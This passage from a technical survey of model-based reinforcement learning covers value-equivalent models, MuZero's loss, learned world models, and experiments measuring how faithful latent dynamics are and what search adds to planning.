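where v̂π is the value of the policy in the model. This definition needs no set of functions.

The frozen-lamp model meets this condition for every policy that ignores the lamp, because the value of such a policy depends only on the cell. A model would also meet it if the lamp were always off, alternated, or lit once in a hundred steps. There are infinitely many such models, and moving right is the best action in all of them. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the state has no effect on the value of any policy in the set, a model can give that part any dynamics.

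The condition covers every policy in the set. For example, suppose the policy is "go right if the lamp is on, and left otherwise", starting in A with the lamp off. This policy is worth about 0.58 in the environment, where the lamp soon comes on, but 0 in the frozen-lamp model, where it never does. The lamp is irrelevant to reward in the corridor, but relevant to the value of any policy that reacts to it.

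If a model is proper value equivalent for all policies, it gives every policy its true value, so a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Equivalence for all deterministic policies, which never choose at random, is enough, because at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. This weaker requirement also allows more models. Leaving the lamp out of the state, suppose a model has a pit to the left of A that ends the episode without reward. In the environment, a deterministic policy that moves left in A stays there forever and earns nothing, so the pit changes no deterministic policy's value. For a policy that picks either direction with equal probability, the value of A is 0.65 in the environment but 0.28 in the model. Moving right is still the best action in both. The guarantee fails if the set of policies leaves out even one deterministic policy, since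 that policy might be the only optimal one.

A model can misrepresent how the agent moves and still produce optimal plans. Grimm and colleagues trained models of Four Rooms, a small grid of connected rooms, to give every policy its true value. In one model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the environment doesn't allow. The errors balanced out, so the values were still correct, even though anyone watching the agent move through the model would conclude that it was badly broken.

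Some newer systems require even less of the model. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a planner that learns to reach goals from recorded data. It treats two predicted hidden states as equivalent if its value function gives them the same value for the current goal, so the model only has to predict some hidden state with the right value. This requirement is weaker than matching the values of all policies, and it can be too weak. If the corridor also had a cell C on the far side of G, from which moving left reaches G, then B and C would both have an optimal value of 1 but need opposite actions. A model that predicted C when the agent was heading for B would get the optimal value right, but the planner would then choose a move in the wrong direction. The model would fail the test of proper value equivalence, because the policy of always moving right has a value of 1 in B and 0 in C. VPFlow also trains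 its policy to stay close to the actions in the recorded data, which may limit such mistakes.

### From MuZero's loss to value equivalence

MuZero's designers didn't derive its loss from this theory, which came later. Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified version of the loss nevertheless limits how far the model can be from proper value equivalence. Their version keeps the reward and value terms:

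ℓ = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ (yₜ₊ₖ − v̂(zₖ))² + (rₜ₊ₖ − r̂(zₖ))² ]

Here yₜ₊ₖ is the n-step return, as before. The error they bound compares the true value of the agent's policy π with the result of K updates in the model, starting from that true value:

‖ vπ − Ûπᴷ vπ ‖² ≤ C · E[ℓ]

If the left side is zero, the model gives π its true value. The proof splits the left side into three kinds of error: the value network's error on the starting hidden state, its error after K unrolled steps, and the reward errors along the way. All three also appear in the loss. The bound holds even though the loss is computed from individual samples and the left side from averages, because the average squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error.

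It depends on several simplifications:

- The loss uses squared errors instead of the cross-entropy that MuZero uses in Atari, and has no policy term.
- The value that the search finds equals the value network's own prediction. In practice MuZero searches because the two differ.
- The value network's largest error in any state is at most g times its typical error in the states the agent visits.
- The average is over the states that the agent's current policy visits in the long run.

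The constant C can be large. With MuZero's Atari settings (K = 5, n = 10, γ = 0.997) and g = 1, its smallest possible value, the paper's formula gives a C of about 4,800. Guaranteeing a typical value error below 0.1 would then require a loss of about two millionths. When returns are random, even a perfect model can't reach a loss that low, because the targets vary. The bound explains why lowering the loss pushes the model towards correct values, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular trained model's values are accurate. A later section covers tests of whether trained models reach value equivalence.

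A more serious limit is that the bound covers only the policy that generated the data, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. If the agent has only ever moved right, the corridor model with the false reward of 2 for moving left twice predicts every reward and value in the data correctly, and is proper value equivalent for "always right". But a planner that examined every path would go left for the false reward.

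Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and training the model to predict the values of those policies too. On 57 Atari games with 500 million frames each, this gave a small but significant improvement in median score over the same version of MuZero without the extra loss. They list the role of approximation errors and guarantees for arbitrary sets of policies as open problems.

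### When the model itself is random

Both results above concern exact averages, but training uses samples. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) asked which losses of this type still lead to the right model when the model draws its predictions at random. They call a loss uncalibrated if a wrong model or value function can minimize it even when the correct one is available.

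The loss in iterative value-aware model learning (IterVAML) trains only the model, by unrolling it and comparing the value of the predicted state with the value of the state that actually followed. The MuZero loss trains both the model and the value function, by comparing the value of the predicted state with a target built from real rewards and a later value.

The problem appears when we change the corridor so that the step into G pays 1 only if the lamp is on when the agent leaves B. The episode ends either way. The lamp comes on 60% of the time. If it is off in B, the agent does best to go back to A and try again. The optimal values are 1 for B with the lamp on, 0.72 for B with the lamp off, and 0.80 for A.

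Suppose we train a model on the move from A to B. The model samples a lamp setting, and the loss is the squared difference between the value of the sampled setting and the value of the real one. The loss is zero when the two settings match and the same positive number whenever they differ. A correct model samples "on" 60% of the time, as often as the real lamp is on, so the settings differ in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases. If a model always samples "on", they differ in only 40%. The wrong model therefore has the lower loss, and it gives A a value of 0.9.

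The reason is a variance term. For a fixed target y and a random prediction ŝ′,

E[ (V(ŝ′) − y)² ] = ( E[V(ŝ′)] − y )² + Var[ V(ŝ′) ]

The first part measures whether the average prediction is right, which is what value equivalence requires. The second penalises any randomness in the model, so training favours models with too little randomness. Voelcker and colleagues remove the second part by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance of their values, and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the corrected loss is lowest at exactly 60%. A similar problem arises when researchers train value functions directly on the Bellman equation, but there the extra samples would have to come from the environment, which usually can't repeat the same step, whereas a model can produce as many samples as necessary.

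Even with the correction, the MuZero loss is unsuitable for learning values. Suppose the model is perfect. When it draws "on", the real lamp is on in 60% of cases and off in the other 40%, so the average target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.72 ≈ 0.89. The average target is the same when it draws "off", so training pulls both values towards 0.89, when they should be 1 for "on" and 0.72 for "off". Subtracting the variance ensures only that the average is right. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and ordinary temporal-difference learning for the values.

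| Loss | With a deterministic model | With a random model |
|---|---|---|
| IterVAML | Calibrated | Uncalibrated, but the correction fixes it |
| MuZero | Calibrated | Uncalibrated, and the correction doesn't fix the values of individual states |
| Temporal-difference learning, without a model | Calibrated for values | Calibrated for values |

The original MuZero avoids both problems because it is deterministic. Stochastic MuZero is not deterministic, but Voelcker and colleagues point out that it uses the same loss. During training, however, its encoder picks the chance code from the real next observation instead of drawing it independently, so the mismatch in this example shouldn't arise in the same form.

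A deterministic model can also give correct values in a random environment, at least one step ahead. After the move from A, it needs only a hidden state with a value of 0.89. No lamp setting has this value, but a hidden state can lie between the codes for "on" and "off". Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic model exists if the environment's states form a connected continuum, the encoder gives each state its own code, and the encoder, transitions and values are all continuous. The average of several values lies between the lowest and the highest, so some state in the continuum has exactly that value. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model.

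It also doesn't cover deeper searches, which undervalue B as MuZero's search did in the earlier lamp example. From the half-lit state, moving right has a predicted reward of 0.6 and moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so a search that continues past B values it at 0.72 instead of 0.89.

A consistency loss pulls the prediction towards the average of the encodings for "on" and "off". The value at that average is generally 0.89 only if the value function is linear in the hidden state, apart from a constant. Otherwise, the two losses pull the prediction towards different points.

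Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments, where it reliably gave the lowest value error except when the environment was nearly deterministic. They also tested it on seven simulated control tasks. It clearly improved agents trained with the MuZero loss on the humanoid tasks but mattered less on the dog tasks. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness. The researchers suggest that randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit errors in the model. On the humanoid tasks, however, a deterministic model did best.

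### What competence at many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities, even if nobody built a model into it. This seems to contradict the work discussed so far, which suggests that an agent can plan well while knowing little about its environment.

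A goal here is a chain of subgoals, each of which is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the depth. Goals can also offer alternatives, so that achieving any one of several chains counts as success. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For such an agent, the probabilities p̂ recovered from its choices satisfy

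|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for every transition probability p. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for depth 100 and 0.0075 for depth 10,000. Rare events are an exception. If p is one in a thousand, the bound at depth 100 is about 0.005, or five times p itself, so the agent may know nothing about that event.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state and never chooses actions at random. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. For the last assumption to hold in the corridor, G would have to lead back to A instead of ending the episode.

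The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the lamp comes on when the agent moves left from A with the lamp off. The agent has to make this move ten times, and can aim for either of two outcomes:

- the lamp comes on at most r times, in which case its first action must be left
- the lamp comes on more than r times, in which case its first action must be right

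A perfect agent picks the likelier outcome. If the lamp comes on 50% of the time, "more than r" is likelier up to r = 4, and "at most r" is likelier from r = 5. If the lamp comes on 80% of the time, the agent changes its choice at r = 8 instead. The observer asks about each r in turn and estimates the probability from the r at which the choice changes. More trials give a finer estimate, and an imperfect agent makes the point of change less clear.

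This method fails for goals that the agent must achieve at the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every such goal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if the goal is to have the lamp on at the next step, left and right are equally good whether the chance is 10% or 90%, so we can't learn the chance from which one the agent chooses.

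In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became good at deeper goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free route leads to general agents, but they prove only that the policy determines the probabilities. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It also doesn't show that the probabilities have a readable form anywhere in the agent's hidden state. A later section discusses extracting a model to interpret an agent.

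### Extensions and objections

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) drops two of the assumptions. The theorem also holds for agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below ½, because at ½ an agent could flip a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n.

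The extension to agents that don't observe the full state is odder, because it holds even if the agent's observations are all identical. In that case an optimal agent makes one informed decision, which alternative to aim for, and then moves at random until it happens to complete the task. Cifuentes explains that the result holds because the goals refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing, and because there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

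In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that the agent is competent at every goal. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that looks only at the current state will do worse than that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Richens and colleagues require competence only up to a fixed depth, and their agents can remember the past, which they must do to count how often the lamp has come on.

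The more useful part of the paper deals with single transitions. Lu and colleagues construct goals that depend on one transition only, and check whether the agent is competent at those. If it is, the recovered probability has an error of at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 0.037, half the earlier bound. The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so an agent can use the check to confirm what it knows about a transition but not to find an unknown probability. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were on transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when the task depended on transitions that had failed.

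When an agent isn't competent, its behaviour can fit a false model. For example, an agent that keeps walking left in the corridor looks competent under a model that places G on the left. Lu and colleagues prove that some such model always exists, so inferring an agent's model from its behaviour requires independent evidence that the behaviour works.

An optimal policy for a single reward reveals much less about the environment than a policy that can achieve many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that if all environments are equally likely beforehand, an optimal deterministic policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. The policy chooses one of m actions in each state, and each choice contributes log m bits. With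 four states and two actions, the total is 4 bits, but the transition probabilities are real numbers that no finite number of bits can specify exactly. In a LessWrong explainer, the researchers add that maximising a reward is a more conventional goal than repeating one transition many times and counting the results.

### One task and many

The results are consistent once the set of tasks is specified. In the original corridor, G gives a reward whether or not the lamp is on, so a model can give the lamp any dynamics. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to an agent trained only on this task. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions must also handle goals that depend on the lamp, such as "make the lamp come on more than four times in ten".

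Now let G pay only when the lamp is on, as in the example above. The frozen-lamp model immediately fails. It gives A a value of 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, while the true value is the same in both cases. A hidden state for B must now record the lamp. A hidden state for A still doesn't need to, because the lamp changes at random before the agent can use it. But the model must have the right chance of finding the lamp on in B, since the value of A depends on it:

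| Chance that the lamp is on | Value of A | Best actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.57 | Right in A; in B, right if the lamp is on, otherwise left |
| 50% | 0.76 | The same |
| 75% | 0.85 | The same |

The best actions are the same in every row, so someone who saw only the optimal policy for this task could tell that the lamp sometimes comes on, but not how often. The values determine the exact probability, and MuZero trains on values. An agent that stored only its policy could discard the probability without ever acting worse on this task.

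With more tasks, the policy also reveals the chance that the lamp is on. Suppose A also has an exit that gives a fixed reward x and ends the episode. If the lamp is on half the time, the agent should take the exit when x is above 0.76 and walk to B when x is below 0.76. An agent that chooses correctly for every x switches at 0.76, and an observer can infer the 50% chance from that switching point. The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues let an observer infer the probability of every transition in the same way.

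The set of value-equivalent models also shrinks as tasks are added. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), which studies when a model can be recovered from an agent's action values, points out that MuZero and similar algorithms learn value-equivalent models but leave open whether their training allows only one possible model. Neither theory settles whether a MuZero network trained on a single Atari game tracks things on the screen that never affect the score.

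## Measuring how far the model departs from the environment

Researchers can test a learned model's predictions without knowing what the numbers in its hidden state mean. They take a recorded trajectory and compute two paths through the space of hidden states. For the encoded path, the encoder computes a hidden state at each step from the real observations. The unrolled path starts at the same hidden state, but the dynamics function computes the rest using only the recorded actions. If the model predicts its own future hidden states correctly, the two paths coincide.

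A gap between the encoded and unrolled paths doesn't prove that an agent will plan badly. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in A and moves left, right and right. If the encoder counts the steps to G, the encoded path is 2, 2, 1, 0. If the dynamics function instead uses 12 for A, 11 for B and 10 for G, and all later calculations use only the last digit, the unrolled path is 2, 12, 11, 10. The paths differ at every step after the start, but the model still predicts every reward and value correctly, and MuZero's loss does not penalise the difference.

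### Two paths in MountainCar

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found a gap of this kind in trained agents in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained small versions of MuZero on MountainCar, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain speed. The environment's state is two numbers, position and velocity, while the model's hidden state had four or eight. To plot the four-number hidden states in three dimensions, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

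Before training, the encoder put nearly all states in the same small region. After training, the hidden states filled much more of the space, and the grid of positions and velocities was recognisable as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and squeezed in others. This is weak evidence that rewards and values are enough to teach a model the state. MuZero had no target for position or velocity, but its encoder received both as input, and a smooth function of two numbers tends to produce a curved sheet anyway.

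The way the sheet bends is more informative. Some low-value states lie right next to high-value states on the grid, even though the car can't move directly between them. The encoder placed these states far apart. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the encoder groups states that the car can quickly move between. But in MountainCar those states also have similar values, so the encoder may be grouping states by value instead.

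When they drew both paths for a successful run, the unrolled path lay in a completely different region from the encoded one. They saw this repeatedly across experiments, and tried adding one of two penalties to MuZero's loss:

L_c = Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − sg(h(oₜ₊ₖ))‖²

L_d = Σₖ ‖D(ẑₖ) − oₜ₊ₖ‖²

Here ẑₖ is the hidden state after k unrolled steps, h is the encoder and D is an added decoder. L_c is a consistency loss like TD-MPC2's, although the paper calls it contrastive. L_d is a reconstruction loss on the unrolled hidden state.

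Both penalties brought the paths closer together, and L_c had the larger effect. Both also sped up learning on MountainCar, L_c again more so, although all versions eventually performed equally well. On CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, neither penalty clearly helped. Plain MuZero solved that task in about 75% of training runs. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the penalties matter more when rewards are sparse, as in MountainCar, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

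They also tested how long the agents could act without new observations. A "blindfolded" agent receives a real observation only once every x steps and relies on its unrolled hidden state in between. On MountainCar, every version still solved the task with x = 10, even though training had unrolled the models for only three steps. Plain MuZero could therefore choose good actions from hidden states far from the encoded path. With longer gaps, only the four-number version with the consistency loss kept solving the task, even at x = 200, the length of a whole episode. This test used a single training run of each version.

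### A definition of a faithful model

De Vries and colleagues compared the paths by eye, which isn't practical for a hidden state with hundreds of numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, define what it would mean for the paths to match and give a score for how closely they do. Let e(s) be the hidden state that the encoder computes when the environment is in state s, T(s, a) the true next state, and g the dynamics function. They call a model faithful if

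- e is invertible, so the hidden state determines the environment's state
- g(e(s), a) = e(T(s, a)), so predicting the next hidden state gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what follows.

The definition allows any invertible recoding of the hidden state, as long as g changes to match and the model leaves nothing out. The corridor model that counts the steps to G satisfies the equation, but it isn't invertible because it omits the lamp. Planning with it still works perfectly, so faithfulness is a much stricter requirement than value equivalence. The definition also assumes a deterministic environment, since no function g could predict the next setting of a random lamp.

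The score is called latent rollout consistency (LRC). For a horizon of H steps,

LRC(H) = 1 − Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − ẑᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where zᵢ is the encoded hidden state H steps into episode i, ẑᵢ is the unrolled hidden state at the same step, and z̄ is the average of the encoded ones over all episodes. A score of 1 (or 100%) means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than always predicting the average. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, the encoded values in three episodes are 1, 2 and 3, and the unrolled values are 1, 2 and 2. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so LRC is 0.5.

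If the unrolled values were instead 11, 12 and 13, LRC would be −149, even if the rest of the model could use these codes well. LRC would therefore be a harsh test of plain MuZero. It is a fairer test of the three systems in the study, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, because each has a loss term that compares predicted hidden states with encoded ones.

### High reward with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained these systems on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pole upright and balance it. In this version of CartPole, it has to do the same by moving a cart attached to the pole. In Reacher, it moves the tip of a two-joint arm to a target. They trained four models for each combination of system, task and input (the simulator's true state or images), 72 in total. For each task, they tested the models on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions, chosen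 to cover a wide range of positions and speeds. Because DreamerV3's predictions are random, they averaged 500 samples to get its unrolled path.

Models trained from images often earned high rewards despite poor predictions. On CartPole, where the maximum reward is about 1,000, TD-MPC2 earned 878 when it learned from states, and its LRC was 97.4% at 10 steps and 83.4% at 30. A version that received one image at a time, along with the true velocities, earned 865, but its LRC at 30 steps was 5.0%.

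LeWM trained from images had an LRC of 96.7% at 10 steps on CartPole but scored only 151. Accurate predictions over 10 steps are not enough for this task, because swinging the pole up takes much longer.

The paper's abstract says that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully, which is too strong for models trained from states. On CartPole, LeWM trained from states had an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps and earned a reward of 757, which the paper counts as high.

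To check whether the pattern extends beyond three simple tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider analysed the published TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, which learned 30 control tasks from states. The Spearman correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps, which compares the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.11 (p = 0.56), so tasks with better predictions did not tend to have higher rewards. On most tasks with a simulated walker, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. LRC tended to be lower on tasks with more state variables (a correlation of −0.53). Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a weak positive relationship, and comparing tasks doesn't show whether a better model would increase the reward on a given task.

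### Planning on the dynamics alone

TD-MPC2 can earn high rewards with poor long-range predictions because its controller unrolls the model for only three steps and uses the value function to estimate the reward after that. To test how well the dynamics function alone supports planning, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider froze the trained model and did not use its reward, value or policy networks. A separate small network translated each predicted hidden state into physical quantities such as the pole's angle, and the planner searched for actions that would bring these closest to the goal. They repeated this with planning horizons from 1 to 75 steps, or up to 40 for Reacher.

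On Pendulum and CartPole, planning 10 or fewer steps ahead was hardly better than acting at random. The pole has to swing back and forth before it can reach the top, so a planner without a value function has to plan further ahead. With horizons of 20 to 50 steps, models trained from states scored about 900, as much as the original controller. Models trained from images never scored above about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole.

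On Reacher, planning one step ahead already earned a reward of about 950, because moving the arm towards the target is nearly always right. Reward on this task is therefore almost useless for judging the model's long-range predictions.

Some of the failure with images may come from the translating network rather than the dynamics. The translating network learned from hidden states that the encoder produced, and unrolled hidden states can drift into regions its training didn't cover.

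### What a probe can detect

The translating network is a probe, a small network trained to predict a known quantity from the hidden state of a frozen model. Researchers encode episodes for which the simulator recorded the true state, then train the probe to predict, for example, the pole's angular velocity from the hidden state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained one probe for each state variable on 80% of the episodes and scored it on the other 20%. Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so a probe tested on steps from its training episodes could score well by memorising them.

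They report a probe's average error as a percentage of the average error of a control network trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling leaves the control nothing useful to learn from its input, so it can do little better than predict a typical value. If the control is off by 2 metres per second on average and the probe by 0.1 metres per second, the reported error is 5%. An error of 100% means the probe does no better than the control.

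A low probe error means that the information is in the hidden state, but it doesn't measure how accurate the dynamics function is. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with a CartPole planner that has no learned parts. It uses the real simulator as its model, with varying amounts of noise added to the simulator's predictions. In one version, the hidden state is the true state. A probe can then read every variable perfectly, however noisy the predictions are, because it examines only the present hidden state. In another version, an invertible function scrambles the state first. A nonlinear probe can learn to undo the scrambling, and noise in the predictions doesn't affect it either. Probes can detect the fault in a third version, where the simulator's predictions are exact but the encoder is noisy.

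Probes test whether the hidden state contains the environment's state, while LRC tests whether the dynamics function predicts the hidden state correctly.

### Velocity and scrambled inputs

Probes on the 72 models recovered positions well from both kinds of input, with errors of 7% or less in most conditions. Velocities were harder to recover, with errors of up to 22%, and models trained from images did consistently worse. As with the ball in Pong, the encoder has to estimate the pole's velocity from several frames. A small error in that estimate puts the predicted position further off at each later step.

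To test how much this matters, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the image models on CartPole and gave the encoder the true velocities of the cart and pole as an extra input. During the test, the model received these velocities only at the start of the unrolled path. The table gives LRC at 10 steps and the probe's velocity error, both in percent. DreamerV3 always processes one image at a time and carries earlier information in its recurrent state.

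| Input | DreamerV3: LRC | Velocity error | TD-MPC2: LRC | Velocity error | LeWM: LRC | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 | 2.28 | 97.4 | 1.18 | 100.0 | 0.73 |
| Images (three frames for TD-MPC2 and LeWM) | 63.8 | 9.51 | 29.6 | 11.45 | 96.7 | 10.16 |
| The same images and velocities | 37.9 | 8.06 | 80.8 | 1.90 | 99.6 | 1.29 |
| One frame | – | – | 27.7 | 130.61 | 79.4 | 130.39 |
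| One frame and velocities | – | – | 79.5 | 1.81 | 99.3 | 1.28 |

Missing velocities explain only part of the problem. Adding them greatly improved TD-MPC2's predictions at 10 steps, but not enough to match the model trained from states. The difference is much larger over longer horizons. At 30 steps, the one-frame version with velocities had an LRC of 5.0%, compared with 83.4% for the model trained from states.

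Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write that the velocities had no effect on DreamerV3, but its LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. They suggest that this may be because only the posterior receives the velocities, while the prior has to predict without them.

Better predictions did not reliably increase reward. TD-MPC2's reward was already high and changed little. LeWM's reward rose from 151 to 178 with three frames and from 171 to 195 with one. Both results were still far below the 757 it reached from states.

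LeWM's result with one frame also shows why LRC isn't enough by itself. The probe couldn't recover any velocity from this model's hidden state, but the model's LRC was 79.4%. A hidden state is easier to predict when it leaves out the quantities that are hard to predict.

Images also differ from states by encoding positions in a complicated, nonlinear form. To separate this effect from that of missing information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained the systems on CartPole's five state variables after passing them through a fixed, invertible scrambling network with up to three layers. LeWM could swing up the pole with one layer of scrambling but not with two, and its LRC fell along with its reward. The probe's position error rose from about 0.5% to over 1.5%, which would normally still count as excellent. Because the scrambled input still determines the state exactly, the failures in this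 experiment must come from difficulty in learning a usable representation and its dynamics.

### How far to trust the score

LRC depends on each model's hidden state, and the three systems have hidden states of different sizes and shapes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also evaluated predictions in physical units by applying the probes to the unrolled hidden states and comparing the results with the simulator's true states. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81. Most of the image models scored better in physical units, but the ranking of the systems was the same, and high reward still occurred alongside inaccurate predictions.

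Another objection is that the test used random actions, while a trained agent mostly visits the states its own policy leads to. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the test with each model's own controller choosing the actions, LRC stayed the same or fell in every case but one. The exception was LeWM trained from images on Reacher, whose LRC had collapsed within a few steps on random actions but levelled off near 70% with its own controller. The lower scores elsewhere don't necessarily mean larger errors. LRC divides the errors by how much the hidden states vary, and a trained controller visits a narrower range of states, so the same absolute errors would give a lower score.

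The study covers only simple, deterministic tasks with continuous actions and doesn't test MuZero. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider leave open whether the results extend to environments with chance events, hidden information or many more variables. They present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all latent models fail in this way.

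A high LRC can also be misleading. In Reacher, the target stays still during an episode but moves between episodes. A hidden state that recorded only the target's position would be perfectly predictable, with an LRC of 100%, but would contain no information about the arm. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) therefore adds a retrieval test, which checks whether the model's prediction is closer to the encoding of the real future observation than to any of 512 others. Guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

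The two scores can differ widely, as they did for their own model, which trains on long unrolled sequences of images without any reward. When predicting one second ahead, its better version had an LRC of 93.6% on Pendulum, 97.8% on Reacher and 95.2% on CartPole. Retrieval succeeded in 87.7% of cases on Pendulum and 98.6% on Reacher, but in only 38.7% on CartPole. The rewards were in the same order as the retrieval scores, at 826 on Pendulum, 895 on Reacher and 232 on CartPole. Three tasks can't establish that retrieval predicts reward in general, but here planning failed on CartPole despite a high LRC.

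In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether TD-MPC2's predictions could come from memory alone. They trained 35 models on a pendulum task under seven sets of conditions and compared each one with a program that looks up the most similar recorded observation and repeats what followed. Their score measures how close the predicted path is to the real one, allowing for differences in timing. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting that nothing moves.

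At 10 steps, TD-MPC2 with standard settings scored 0.58 and the lookup program 0.28, and the difference was statistically significant under six of the seven conditions. So the model had learned more than a list of past trajectories. But a version of the real simulator with badly distorted gravity, friction and motor strength scored 0.59, so even a model with the wrong physics can do this well over 10 steps. At 25 steps, TD-MPC2 scored −0.01 and was not significantly better under any condition than predicting no motion.

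Francisco and colleagues also edited part of the hidden state and compared the change in the model's predictions with the change in the simulator after a corresponding edit to the true state. A model whose predictions didn't change would have a relative error of 1. TD-MPC2's error with standard settings was 1.00 after 5 steps, 1.61 after 10 and 2.09 after 25, so after 10 and 25 steps it was less accurate than a model that ignored the edit. These figures depend on a linear map from hidden states to observations, which they fitted on states with unusually high speeds. If TD-MPC2 encodes the pendulum's motion nonlinearly, or outside the part of the hidden state they edited, its dynamics may be better than the errors suggest.

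## Testing what planning adds and where it misleads

An agent like MuZero can benefit from search in three ways. When it acts, search may find a better action than the policy network would choose. During training, search provides better policy targets. Searching during training games also improves the data, because the agent reaches situations that a weaker player would rarely see. Prediction scores such as LRC don't measure how much each benefit contributes. To find out, researchers have switched search off in one place at a time, replaced the learned model with the real environment, and given planners more time than usual.

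### Switching search on and off

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared five versions of MuZero. The versions differ in whether they compute training targets with a full tree search or by looking one step ahead, and in whether they choose moves in training games by full search or by sampling from the policy network. Only the complete MuZero also searches in the final test.

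They trained ten agents of each version on eight tasks. Two are Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero. Minipacman is a small game with randomly generated mazes, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that a wrong push can make unsolvable. The others are 9 × 9 Go and three simulated control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), running (Cheetah) and standing up (Humanoid). The table gives median scores on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the complete MuZero scores 100.

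| Task | Search for data only | Search for targets only | Search for both, none in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

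The version with neither had a median of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore comes during training, with targets and data contributing about equally on average. But the results varied widely between tasks. An agent that searched only to collect data learned nothing in Sokoban, and one that searched only to compute its targets learned nothing in Acrobot. The Acrobot failure was partly due to the model, since the same version earned reward once Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing observations. They tried this loss on five tasks, and the pattern of results otherwise stayed much the same.

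The version with neither kind of search also trained its model to predict only one step ahead, while all the others predicted five. Some of the improvement over its score of 46.7 may therefore come from training on longer predictions rather than from search.

When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the policy network still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped a lot in Go but made agents worse in Minipacman.

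### Searching more in the test

Searching during the final test raised the median score from 90.3 to 100, but two tasks account for most of the large gains. Acrobot's score rose from 203 to 620, and the share of Go games won against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, rose from 40% to 72%. On the other six tasks, the policy network alone scored within about 12% of the complete agent.

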